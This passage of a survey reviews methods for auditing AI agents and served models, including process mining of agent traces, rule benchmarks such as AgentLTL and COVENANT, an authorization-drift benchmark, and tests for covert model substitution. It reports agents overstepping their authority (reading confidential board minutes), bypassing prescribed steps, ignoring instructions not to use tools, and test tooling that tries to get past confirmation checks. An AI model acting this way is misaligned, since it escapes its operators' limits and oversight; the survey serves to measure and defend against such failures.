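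The researchers applied ATLAS to a security-testing agent, with 20 runs on each of twelve practice machines. In one scenario, the chain showed that the agent finished immediately after finding the information it needed in only 30% of cases, and kept exploring first in the rest. A developer reading a single run would not know how often the agent kept exploring.

The chains also contained information that other models could use. When software followed the chain and suggested one step at a time, a smaller model's success rate rose from 1.7% to 38.3% across 60 runs. A fixed summary of the most common successful path raised it to only 11.7%.

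The individual probabilities have less support. One chain had 57 states but at most 400 steps of data (20 runs of up to 20 turns), or about seven steps per state. With so little data, the probability estimates are very uncertain and Alergia's merging test is weak.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used the chains to describe behavior and guide other models, and left detecting deviations from expected behavior to future work. An auditor who used ATLAS to detect them would have to label the agent's runs and the reference with the same categories. If the language model chose new categories for each version of an agent, a change in the labels could look like a change in behavior.

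### Comparing agents with their instructions

Two smaller process-mining studies did compare inferred models with intended behavior. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David studied a toy calculator made up of three agents. One agent broke a formula into steps, another calculated the result with arithmetic tools, and a manager delegated the work, with instructions not to call any tools itself.

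The researchers ran the system 290 times on the same formula and inferred a model of which agent called which tool. In most runs, the manager did the arithmetic itself. It still called some tools after the researchers gave it an empty tool list, and stopped only when they also made the written instructions stricter. The inferred model also showed the calculator using its tool for parentheses, although the formula had none.

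Fournier and colleagues also calculated how many runs they would need to see a rare choice. Seeing a branch that the agent takes 1% of the time requires about 300 runs that reach the decision, in line with the rule of three. Only 122 of their 290 runs reached the decision they were studying, so they would have needed about 418 more runs.

In *COMPASS*, Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth examined an agent that answers questions about a supply-chain database. The agent is supposed to search for the relevant companies, look up how the database describes them and only then write a query. For each version of the prompt, they asked the agent 69 questions ten times each, which gave 690 runs.

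Their process model showed that the agent went straight from the search to the query after 14% of searches in runs that the agent itself judged unsuccessful and 9% in the others. After the researchers added a list of allowed and restricted actions to the prompt, the overall figure fell from 10% to 5%.

Following the procedure more closely did not always improve the answers. The F1 score, which combines the completeness and correctness of the results, changed as follows:

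| Links the agent had to follow | Original prompt | Prompt with restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Two | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Three | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Four | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Dorsch and colleagues suggest that the fixed steps made the agent more reliable but also more rigid, which hurt its performance on the hardest questions. A reference model can itself be wrong for some tasks, and a conformance score would not show this.

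### Testing an agent through its chat window

Sometimes a tester can see an agent's conversation but not its tool calls. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a graph from the chat text alone. A language model labels each reply with an activity, and the graph links consecutive activities. For an airline agent, this gave 46 activities, including requests for confirmation.

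Their software, AgentEval, then uses the graph to find points where the agent should check something before it continues. It leads a new conversation to such a point and tries to get past the check, for example by saying "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation. Across four agents, the tests covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 different checks per agent. When AgentEval received a summary of the graph instead of specific points to test, it covered 2.0 to 7.0 fewer.

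The graph describes what the agent did during exploration, so it can't serve as a reference model. If the agent never asked for confirmation, the graph would contain no confirmation step. Lin and colleagues specify the intended behavior separately, as pass and fail criteria for each test. To evaluate AgentEval, they also used an auditor with access to the agent's source code.

Across these studies, the inferred models had different points of comparison:

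| Study | What the researchers compared the inferred model with | Intended behavior? |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Held-out traces and the outcome of each run | No |
| Tran-Truong and Le | Held-out runs from a simulated chain | No |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | Nothing; they described behavior and guided other models | No |
| Fournier and colleagues | The agents' written instructions | Yes |
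| Dorsch and colleagues | The expected order of tool use | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues | Nothing directly; they used the graph to generate tests | Only through the tests |

Fournier's and Dorsch's groups found deviations by inspecting process diagrams and counting particular transitions. Neither group calculated a distance, such as a bisimulation distance, between the inferred model and a formal reference.

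### Which deviations the labels can show

The calculator study found the manager's violation because each label combined the agent's name with the tool's name. If the labels had recorded only the tool, a multiplication by the manager would have looked the same as one by the calculator. The log would have shown correct arithmetic in a reasonable order, and collecting more data with the same labels would not have exposed the problem.

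Cho and colleagues made the opposite choice for SWE-agent, grouping 175 commands into seven categories, such as "search", "edit" and "execute". This makes the automaton small and easy to read. But if running a test and deleting a folder both count as "execute", the automaton cannot show that the agent deleted something it should have kept.

The refund agent sends the same kind of message after an LRN run, which skips the check, as after an LCRN run, so a graph built from the conversation would not show the omission. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find faults that never appear in the agent's text. A log of tool calls would show the missing check, but it could miss that the agent told a customer the wrong refund amount.

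Neither fitness nor failure prediction reliably shows whether the labels are detailed enough. Cho and colleagues repeated their analysis with labels that recorded only who had sent each message. This left two labels for SWE-agent, but fitness was still 1.000. The AUROC for predicting failure from the variety of events in a run was 0.663 with two labels and 0.659 with eighteen.

The coarse labels did more harm elsewhere. The more detailed labels predicted failure at least as well as the coarse ones in ten of the twelve datasets. The difference reached 0.05 or more only in the four datasets where coarsening left three or fewer labels, including all three from τ²-bench. But these tests measured task success, and labels that predict success may still fail to show that an agent broke a rule.

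An auditor can instead start from the written procedure and choose labels that separate permitted actions from forbidden ones. The rule "the manager must not use tools" requires a label for who acted, and "refunds over $500 need approval" requires one for the amount. The auditor can then insert known violations into copies of the raw records and check whether they are still visible after labeling. Lin and colleagues test AgentEval in a similar way, by planting faults in which an agent skips a required step or states a wrong value.

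## Benchmarks that score agents against written procedures

An auditor who has a written procedure can turn it into a list of rules and check each recorded trace against them, without having to infer a model of the agent. Researchers built several benchmarks that work this way in 2026, and they differ greatly in what they count as a violation.

### DECLARE and finite traces

Much of this work builds on DECLARE, the rule language for business processes mentioned earlier. Pesic and van der Aalst introduced it, according to *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015). An analyst writes a DECLARE model by filling templates with event labels. For the refund agent, the templates might give these rules:

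| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Init(L) | Every run starts with a lookup |
| Precedence(C, R) | A refund can occur only after an eligibility check |
| Response(L, N) | A notification eventually follows every lookup |
| Not responded existence(R, D) | A run with a refund contains no refusal |

*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) defines a trace as compliant with the model if it satisfies every rule. Each template stands for a formula in temporal logic over finite traces. In ordinary temporal logic, runs never end, so observing a run for any length of time can't prove that a notification will never come. On a finite trace, "eventually" means before the run ends, so every finished run can be judged compliant or not.

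A run can also satisfy a rule because the rule never applied. *Exploring Business Process Deviance with Sequential and Declarative Patterns* (2021) distinguishes satisfying a rule from activating it. Only a refund activates Response(R, N), so the rule holds in every run without one. Similarly, an agent that refuses every refund request never breaks the rule "check before paying".

### Which rules software can check during a run

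During a run, a rule has one of four statuses. It may hold or fail, and that verdict may be final or still open to change. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) tracks DECLARE rules in this way. Here are the statuses after each event of LCRRN, the run that paid twice:

| Rule | L | LC | LCR | LCRR | LCRRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before any refund | Holds so far | Holds for good | Holds for good | Holds for good | Holds for good |
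| At most one refund | Holds so far | Holds so far | Holds so far | Fails for good | Fails for good |
| Notification after every lookup | Fails so far | Fails so far | Fails so far | Fails so far | Holds so far |

Elkoussy and Perez call a rule enforceable if it has a "bad prefix", a sequence of events after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. Their software adds each proposed call to the trace and checks for a bad prefix before the call runs. The software could stop the second refund, because LCRR is a bad prefix for "at most one refund".

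The notification rule has no bad prefix, so software can check it only once the run is over. A shop could instead require the agent to call a tool to end each run. The rule then becomes "no ending before a notification", which software can enforce by refusing the call until the agent has sent the notification.

### AgentLTL's formulas and score

AgentLTL, the rule language of Elkoussy and Perez, represents each event as a tool name, its arguments, its result and its position in the trace. Formulas combine statements about calls with temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually". They can also refer to values in the trace, so the shop could require that the agent ran an eligibility check on every order number it refunded. Without the arguments, a check on one order would seem to justify a refund on another.

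Before(C, R) is true only if the first check comes before the first refund, and it is false if either never happens. The shop's 28 correct refusals would all fail it because they contain no refund. To avoid this, the shop would have to write "if a refund occurs, then Before(C, R)".

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a trace is

1 − (total weight of the rules it breaks) / (total weight of all rules)

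Here are two invented weightings for the refund agent, applied to LRN, which skips the check, and LCRR, which pays twice and never notifies the customer:

| | Equal weights | Extra weight on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup comes first | 1 | 1 |
| Check before any refund | 1 | 7 |
| At most one refund | 1 | 1 |
| Notification after every lookup | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of LRN** | **0.75** | **0.30** |
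| **Score of LCRR** | **0.50** | **0.80** |

The two weightings rank the runs in opposite orders. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the logic does not determine the weights, so an auditor should publish the weights along with the list of broken rules.

### Results for seven models

The AgentLTL benchmark has twelve task types built from loops, branches and lists, each at five levels of difficulty. The tools have names like "tool_a" and do fixed integer arithmetic. For each task, a program runs the procedure correctly, records the resulting "gold trace" of 2 to 50 calls, and generates rules from it in six layers:

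| Layer | What the rules check | Weight per rule |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | The agent took the prescribed branch and avoided the forbidden one | 2.0 |
| Prompt arguments | Arguments stated in the prompt are correct | 1.5 |
| Full sequence | All required calls occur in the right order | 4.0 |
| Pair order | Particular pairs of calls occur in the right order | 3.0 |
| Call counts | Each tool runs the right number of times | 3.0 |
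| Exact arguments | All arguments are correct, including computed ones | 1.0 |

Each model completed 360 runs without any enforcement. The table gives the share of checks passed in each layer, the average compliance score and the share of correct final answers:

| Model | Branch | Prompt arguments | Full sequence | Pair order | Call counts | Exact arguments | Score | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
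| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
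| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Every model scored lowest on the full sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually made the right calls with the right arguments and gave the right answer, but rarely made the calls in the prescribed order. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models often batch calls that should run one after another. These tools change nothing outside the calculation, so their order matters only when one call needs another's result, but calling tools out of order would be dangerous in an agent that pays refunds.

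Enforcement had mixed effects. In one setting, the software blocked a call that would break a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it. This raised the compliance scores of five models. Gemma-4-31B's score rose from 0.79 to 0.96, and its correct answers rose from 51% to 91%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score also rose, from 0.74 to 0.82, but its correct answers fell from 94% to 71%. Three of the seven models had their lowest compliance scores in a stricter setting, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

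Elkoussy and Perez also tested a rule that every file, function or class named in an answer must appear in a file the agent had read. Across 160 questions about 16 software projects, Qwen3.5-397B gave the correct answer in about half of its runs, but none of those runs satisfied the rule. Stricter instructions raised the share of runs that satisfied it, mostly because the model more often refused to answer, and a refusal satisfies the rule by naming nothing.

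### COVENANT and permitted traces

*COVENANT* (Wang, Zheng and Wei, 2026) defines conformance as membership in a set. T(W, I) is the set of all traces that the written workflow W permits for a task I, and an agent's run is "workflow-aligned" if its trace belongs to this set. This use of "aligned" is unrelated to the alignments of process mining, which measure how far a trace is from a permitted one.

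The definition covers two kinds of failure. In "trace misalignment", the agent takes the wrong path, for example by skipping a step. In "execution misalignment", it reaches the right step but does it wrongly, for example with the wrong arguments.

COVENANT, software by Wang and his coauthors, uses a language model to convert written instructions into a flowchart. A controller then gives the agent one step at a time and checks each result before moving on. They prove that the flowchart introduces no forbidden paths, provided the language model interprets the instructions correctly.

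They tested 25 combinations of agent software and language model on 120 tasks, with and without COVENANT:

| | Without COVENANT | With COVENANT |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 43.2% | 73.1% |
| Failures attributed to misalignment | 51.0% | 22.6% |
| Other failures | 5.8% | 4.3% |

Success improved in all 25 combinations, but the misalignment figures are weaker evidence. A language model, GLM-5.1, assigned the labels and examined only failed runs, so a run that reached the right result by a forbidden route never counted as misaligned. Among failed runs, the share attributed to misalignment fell only from 90% to 84%, so most of the reduction in misalignment came from fewer failures.

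On airline tasks, success fell by four percentage points with COVENANT. One task required the agent to cancel every reservation that met certain conditions, but with COVENANT it often canceled only one because the flowchart didn't show that the step had to be repeated. A controller that enforces an incomplete reference model can cause errors that the agent would otherwise have avoided.

In a smaller comparison on 85 tasks, the controller and flowchart raised success from 40% to 71%, and checking each step raised it to 74%. So most of the gain seems to come from taking the choice of the next step away from the agent.

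### Less autonomy and more predictable runs

In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) measured how this loss of autonomy affects an agent's behavior. They ran 15,475 trials on business procedures such as classifying dangerous goods. In one condition, the agent received the whole procedure at the start. In the other, a server released one step at a time and waited for the agent to report back.

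For each procedure, they calculated the share of runs that followed the most common sequence of tool calls:

| Model | Whole procedure | One step at a time | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 53% | 58% | +4.6 (−1.8 to 11.3) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65% | 78% | +13.7 (5.8 to 23.0) |
| GLM 5 | 70% | 77% | +7.0 (0.1 to 17.9) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74% | 79% | +4.5 (−0.3 to 10.0) |

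The share rose for all four models, but the increases for Ministral and Kimi could be due to chance. The effect was clearest for procedures with a single path. For dangerous goods, GLM 5 went from six different sequences to one.

A higher share isn't always better. The share stayed between 21% and 37% in procedures with many branches, because different cases require different steps. If the refund agent followed its reference exactly, 60% of its runs would be LCRN, while an agent that refunded every customer would reach 100%.

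These shares cover only runs in which the agent called at least half the expected tools, in any order. By that standard, LRN would count as following the refund procedure because it includes three of the four expected calls. With step-by-step delivery, the proportion of runs that met the standard rose for every model, from 76–95% to 95–99%. But when Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, the proportion fell from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. They caution that the benchmark doesn't list the tools each task needs, so the stricter result depends on how one reconstructs that list.

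Giving agents one step at a time helped most clearly in a procedure for vetting businesses. When the agents received the whole procedure at once, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers were reached by bypassing the prescribed steps. This fell to 0% to 8% when they received one step at a time. However, the change also slightly reduced the three larger models' overall share of correct answers, by 2.5 to 4.7 points.

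The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy. The step-by-step agents also received shorter instructions and extra guidance on each step. Schabert and Peters had also corrected the procedures using records from step-by-step runs of the same tasks, which may have favored those agents.

### Authorization drift

Some rules limit what an agent may access or change. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 648 tasks that an agent can finish within its authority but has a tempting reason to exceed it. In one example, a user wants a summary of a financial report for the marketing team. One agent reads the report and emails a summary, while another also reads confidential board minutes and adds future budget plans to the email.

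Each task has a list of forbidden calls, covering data the agent shouldn't read, tools it shouldn't use, work outside the request and activity after the task should have ended. A run counts as drift if any call matches the tool name and arguments of an entry on the list. A language model separately judges whether the agent completed the task, without seeing the forbidden calls.

Thirteen models took part. These six show the range of results:

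| Model | Completed the task | Crossed a boundary | Completed it without crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Models that completed more tasks usually crossed more boundaries (a correlation of 0.86 across thirteen models). Llama-4-Maverick's low violation rate is weak evidence of restraint, because it completed few tasks. The violations were usually unnecessary. For 86% of tasks, at least one run by one of eight models succeeded without crossing a boundary. For another 5%, every successful run crossed one.

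Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, and its rates are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. During construction, they revised each task until at least two of eight trial runs crossed a boundary, or else sent the task to a human reviewer. One of the two models in those trials, Qwen3.6-35B, had the highest rate in the results. The selection may have favored tasks on which this model in particular was likely to overstep.

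### How reliable the drift labels were

Matching calls against a list gives the same verdict every time, but the verdict is only as good as the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 designed the scenarios, and one person audited 20 of the 648 tasks:

| Audit question | Tasks that passed |
|---|---|
| Does the request sound natural? | 20 of 20 |
| Are the temptations realistic and well labeled? | 20 of 20 |
| Do the tools behave consistently? | 20 of 20 |
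| Is the permitted path workable, with no unnecessary steps? | 14 of 20 |
| Are the criteria for success valid? | 14 of 20 |
| All five | 12 of 20 |

Because the sample is small, the true share of tasks that would pass all five checks could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. If a permitted path is faulty, the agent may have to cross a boundary to finish the task. However, a path could also fail the audit for containing one unnecessary step, so six failures don't mean that six tasks were impossible to complete properly.

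Some entries in the forbidden lists lacked an argument, so they could match harmless calls. The lists also miss any violation their designers did not foresee, and capable models may be especially likely to find such violations.

Labels that require interpretation were harder to validate. Three language models judged whether the first violation in each of 600 runs helped the agent with its task. They agreed 92.4% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.045, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Almost all the labels were the same, so judges who guessed the common answer would also have agreed most of the time. Another coefficient that is less sensitive to this imbalance gave 0.92. With so few exceptions, the data can't show whether the judges would recognize them. These labels don't affect the drift rates.

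### Scores that penalize harmless reordering

Many benchmarks compare an agent's calls with one correct sequence instead of a set of rules. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoAgentBench*, use three such scores for agents that analyze maps. The first compares the sets of tools and ignores their order. The second finds the longest series of calls that appears in the same order in both traces, even with other calls in between. The third counts how many calls match from the start before the first difference. Elkoussy and Perez use a fourth score as part of a training reward, e⁻ᵈ, where d is the edit distance from the correct sequence. (Wrong arguments add half a point.)

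Suppose the refund procedure includes a fraud screen (S), which may run before or after the eligibility check, and the benchmark's correct sequence is LCSRN. One agent runs the screen first, which is harmless. Another skips the check:

| Score | Screen first (LSCRN) | Check skipped (LSRN) |
|---|---|---|
| Same tools, any order | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Longest series in order | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Match from the start | 0.20 | 0.20 |
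| Edit-distance reward | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Rules "C before R" and "S before R" | Both hold | One fails |

Only the rules show what went wrong in the faulty run. Two of the sequence scores don't distinguish it from the harmless run, and the edit-distance reward is higher for the faulty run.

Rules have this advantage only if their author leaves out unnecessary ordering. The AgentLTL benchmark generates its rules from a single gold trace, so its full-sequence rule would also reject LSCRN. This is another reason to be cautious about the benchmark's low sequence scores.

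Sequence scores can also fail to reflect whether the work succeeded. Yu and colleagues tested agents with real mapping tools, which can fail because of incompatible coordinates or missing files. A Gemini model that planned every step in advance and could not adjust had the study's highest score for matching from the start, 61%, but a vision-language model scored its finished maps 3.7 out of 100. A Claude model that could respond to errors matched only 46% from the start, and its maps scored 79.

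### Synthetic tools and real deployments

The AgentLTL, step-by-step and authorization-drift benchmarks all use artificial tools, so researchers can repeat the same situation for every model, know the correct result and provoke violations without hurting anyone. The experiments can show that a model is capable of a particular failure and whether a safeguard reduces it under controlled conditions.

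These benchmarks can't show how often an agent will break a procedure in a real deployment. That depends on what users request, how often they give the agent a reason to break the procedure, and what permissions the agent has. Real tools also time out, return partial results and change without notice. A model that follows a procedure when every call succeeds may abandon it after an error.

A benchmark's simulated tools can be faulty. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse procedure because its simulated barcode tool used the wrong data. An agent that followed the procedure faithfully would have been wrong in 41% of cases, and agents that bypassed the tool did better.

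The effects of enforcement are also hard to judge when tasks have no real consequences. Stopping an arithmetic task halfway does no damage, but if software stops a refund agent after it pays a customer and before the shop records the payment, another agent might pay the customer again. Elkoussy and Perez warn that blocking a call or ending a run can leave a real system in an inconsistent state, and their benchmark doesn't test for this.

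## Audits of deployed models against a trusted copy or a published specification

Auditors can test a model that the public already uses by sending it prompts and comparing its replies with those of a trusted copy or with the developer's published principles.

### Model Equality Testing

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, which anyone can download. A provider can cut costs by quantizing the model, or storing its weights with fewer bits per number, and customers see only the resulting text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test to detect such changes. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy, then tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution.

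As with unit earth movers' conformance, counting exact matches would take far too many samples when replies are long. Gao and colleagues instead give partial credit using a string kernel, a rule for scoring how similar two texts are. Their kernel counts the positions where both texts have the same character. "Refund" and "refuse" match in four positions, so their similarity is 4.

The distance between the two sets of replies is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

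MMD = average similarity within the reference's replies + average similarity within the provider's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose every reply is a single letter, R or D. The reference returns R 60% of the time and the provider 72%. Two replies match with probability 0.520 if both come from the reference, 0.597 if both come from the provider, and 0.544 if one comes from each, so the MMD is about 0.029. It would be zero if the distributions were identical. The auditor compares the measured value with the values that arise by chance when both sets of replies come from the reference.

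In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt from each of the two models being compared, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected a model that had received only 42 steps of extra training more than half the time.

The kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss relationships between positions. Suppose we apply it to event labels from two agents, using a simulated tool that randomly marks half of all orders as eligible. One agent refunds exactly the eligible orders, and the other refunds exactly the ineligible ones. At each position, each label has the same frequency in both logs, so the MMD is zero.

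### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where customers can query a model) from nine companies, serving four of Meta's Llama models. Since 16-bit weights are common and widely accepted, an endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Eleven endpoints failed. The test had a false-alarm rate of 1%, so chance alone would produce fewer than one failure on average. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

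The result depended on the choice of prompts. Fireworks' version of Llama-3.1 8B passed on continuing Wikipedia passages but failed on coding and general chat. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the test misses some real differences. To show that two models are practically the same, the auditor would need an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference considered acceptable.

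Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and that is a different company's model. But a large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On the coding task, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. In some pairs, both versions failed nearly every problem but wrote different wrong answers.

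### How DiFR uses the random seed

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and then picks a token partly at random. The same logits can therefore lead to different replies, so an auditor who sees only the text needs many samples to notice a change. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this randomness by having the provider and the auditor use the same random seed.

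Many systems pick a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total. Suppose "refund" has a logit of 2.0 and "decline" has 1.5, and the seed gives them noise of 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the model should write "decline". If the provider returned "refund", that token's score is the gap, 0.3. Rounding differences between computers can reverse a near tie, but they rarely produce a large gap. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with scores from setups known to run the model as specified.

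With correct settings, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The table shows how well the method separated honest from faulty setups for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. The figures are AUROCs (0.5 is chance):

| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intermediate results stored in 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
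| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The small change in the last row was hard to detect because honest setups on different hardware also varied. Combining the token scores in ways that give more weight to rare large gaps worked better for some small faults.

The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler check measures how unlikely the provider's text is, on average, under the trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this check by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model until the average matched, but their own method still detected the change.

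To use DiFR, an auditor needs the weights, the provider's sampling procedure and control of the seed. The auditor doesn't need to control the seed at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. But if audits used only temperature zero, a dishonest provider could serve the proper model only for those requests.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to the reference. Silicon Flow's resembled those of an 8-bit model, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation template with an older system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message), which probably explained much of their difference. Karvonen and colleagues interpret the high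 scores as evidence of a different setup, not a worse model.

### Partial substitution and honest variation

Work from 2026 has made it easier to detect a complete swap of one model for another. For example, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, a paper on auditing resellers, distinguished honest service from full substitution across 240 pairs of models, using 250 requests per audit.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, identifies models using prompts such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Models have strong, distinctive preferences among the possible answers, so the distribution of their one-word answers works as a fingerprint. The reference can be the developer's own service, so the method also works for models whose weights are secret. With about 120 questions, it wrongly rejected genuine models and wrongly accepted impostors at the same rate, 10.6%. Bruckner also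 compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, and ten pairs differed enough to look like different models. He reports these as differences in output and does not conclude that anyone cheated.

A provider that swaps models for only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for replies that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. It first adjusts for changes that affect all replies, such as a different temperature. It then counts the remaining outliers and compares the total with those from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

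On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In 13 of 16 test settings, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution with 200 requests. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it detected nothing even with 400 requests.

Under the same allowance for honest variation, an adapted version of Model Equality Testing, which used two replies per prompt instead of about ten, had no power to detect a 10% substitution. A separate check with ten replies per prompt also failed, even when a quarter of the replies came from the other model. Accepting a wider range of configurations raises the threshold for an alarm, so small substitutions fall below it.

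Researchers disagree about which configurations are acceptable. API-TAIL counts providers that openly serve 8-bit weights as honest, while *IMMACULATE* (2026) treats 8-bit serving as an attack on customers who expect 16 bits. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) aims to flag changes to the underlying model but not honest changes in temperature. The same endpoint could therefore pass one audit and fail another even if the auditors agree on the data. An auditor should check what the provider promised before calling a difference a violation.

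### SpecEval's three-way consistency

A perfect copy of a model can still behave in ways its developer did not intend. To test for this, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, compare models with their developers' published principles. Their pipeline has three roles:

- **The test maker** turns each statement in the document into scenarios and then into prompts. For "be rationally optimistic", one scenario is a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement.
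- **The candidate** is the model under audit, which answers the prompts.
- **The judge** reads the statement, examples of good and bad replies, and the candidate's answer, then decides whether the answer complies.

Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 language models from six developers on 118 statements, with 20 prompts for each statement. GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts, and people checked a small random sample of them.

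"Three-way consistency" means that a developer's model follows the developer's document according to a judge from the same developer. Ahmed and colleagues consider this a minimum standard, since a developer's own model should at least approve of its own behavior. They report:

| Developer | Document | Statements | Three-way consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's constitution (2023) | 49 | 0.816 |
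| OpenAI | Model Spec (2025) | 46 | 0.759 |
| Google | Rules for the Sparrow chatbot (2022) | 23 | 0.64 |

These scores are a poor basis for ranking the developers, because each row uses a different document, different prompts and a different judge. Google's document was also written for an earlier research system, not for the Gemini models in the test.

The scores also don't measure how often the models break rules in ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues selected prompts that produced a range of good and bad replies. GPT-4.1 was the candidate during this search, so the prompts may have targeted its weaknesses in particular. The models are also several generations old.

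### Developers' own figures and outside audits

OpenAI published its own evaluation in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 specific points in the Model Spec. Each prompt has a short rubric explaining what compliance means. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply complies if the median grade is 6 or 7.

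| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be chance, though part of it may be due to changes OpenAI made to the Model Spec after training the older models. The difference between 89% and 87% is within sampling error for 596 prompts. The model with the highest score also did the grading. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores are not weighted by importance or by how often each situation occurs.

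In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as intended and promises to be open about where it falls short. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, a third-party summary, Anthropic's evaluation uses an investigator model that is given information on 40 areas where the constitution calls for different behavior from that of a generally well-behaved model. The investigator creates situations that force a choice between the two, and each conversation is scored from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. A companion page, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored low on hard constraints compared with the other dimensions.

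Outside researchers have also tested models against both companies' documents. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then tests whether models follow them under pressure over several turns of conversation. Its results are not directly comparable with those of OpenAI's audit, which uses mostly simple everyday requests.

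Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested eight models on rules from both companies' documents and from financial regulations, transparency laws and other texts. Each rule had four prompts: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an adversarial attempt to make the model break the rule. Scores, weighted by each rule's severity, ranged from 0.55 to 0.88. After adjusting for each document's difficulty, Rhodes and Singer found no clear evidence that models follow their own developer's rules better than other models do.

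### When the judge is also a language model

A language-model judge may share the candidate's mistakes. If a model has learned a false medical claim, it may repeat the claim to a user and then, as judge, approve the answer. This risk is greatest in three-way consistency, where the same model produces and judges the answers. A pass is therefore weak evidence of conformance, though a failure is informative because the model rejected its own answer.

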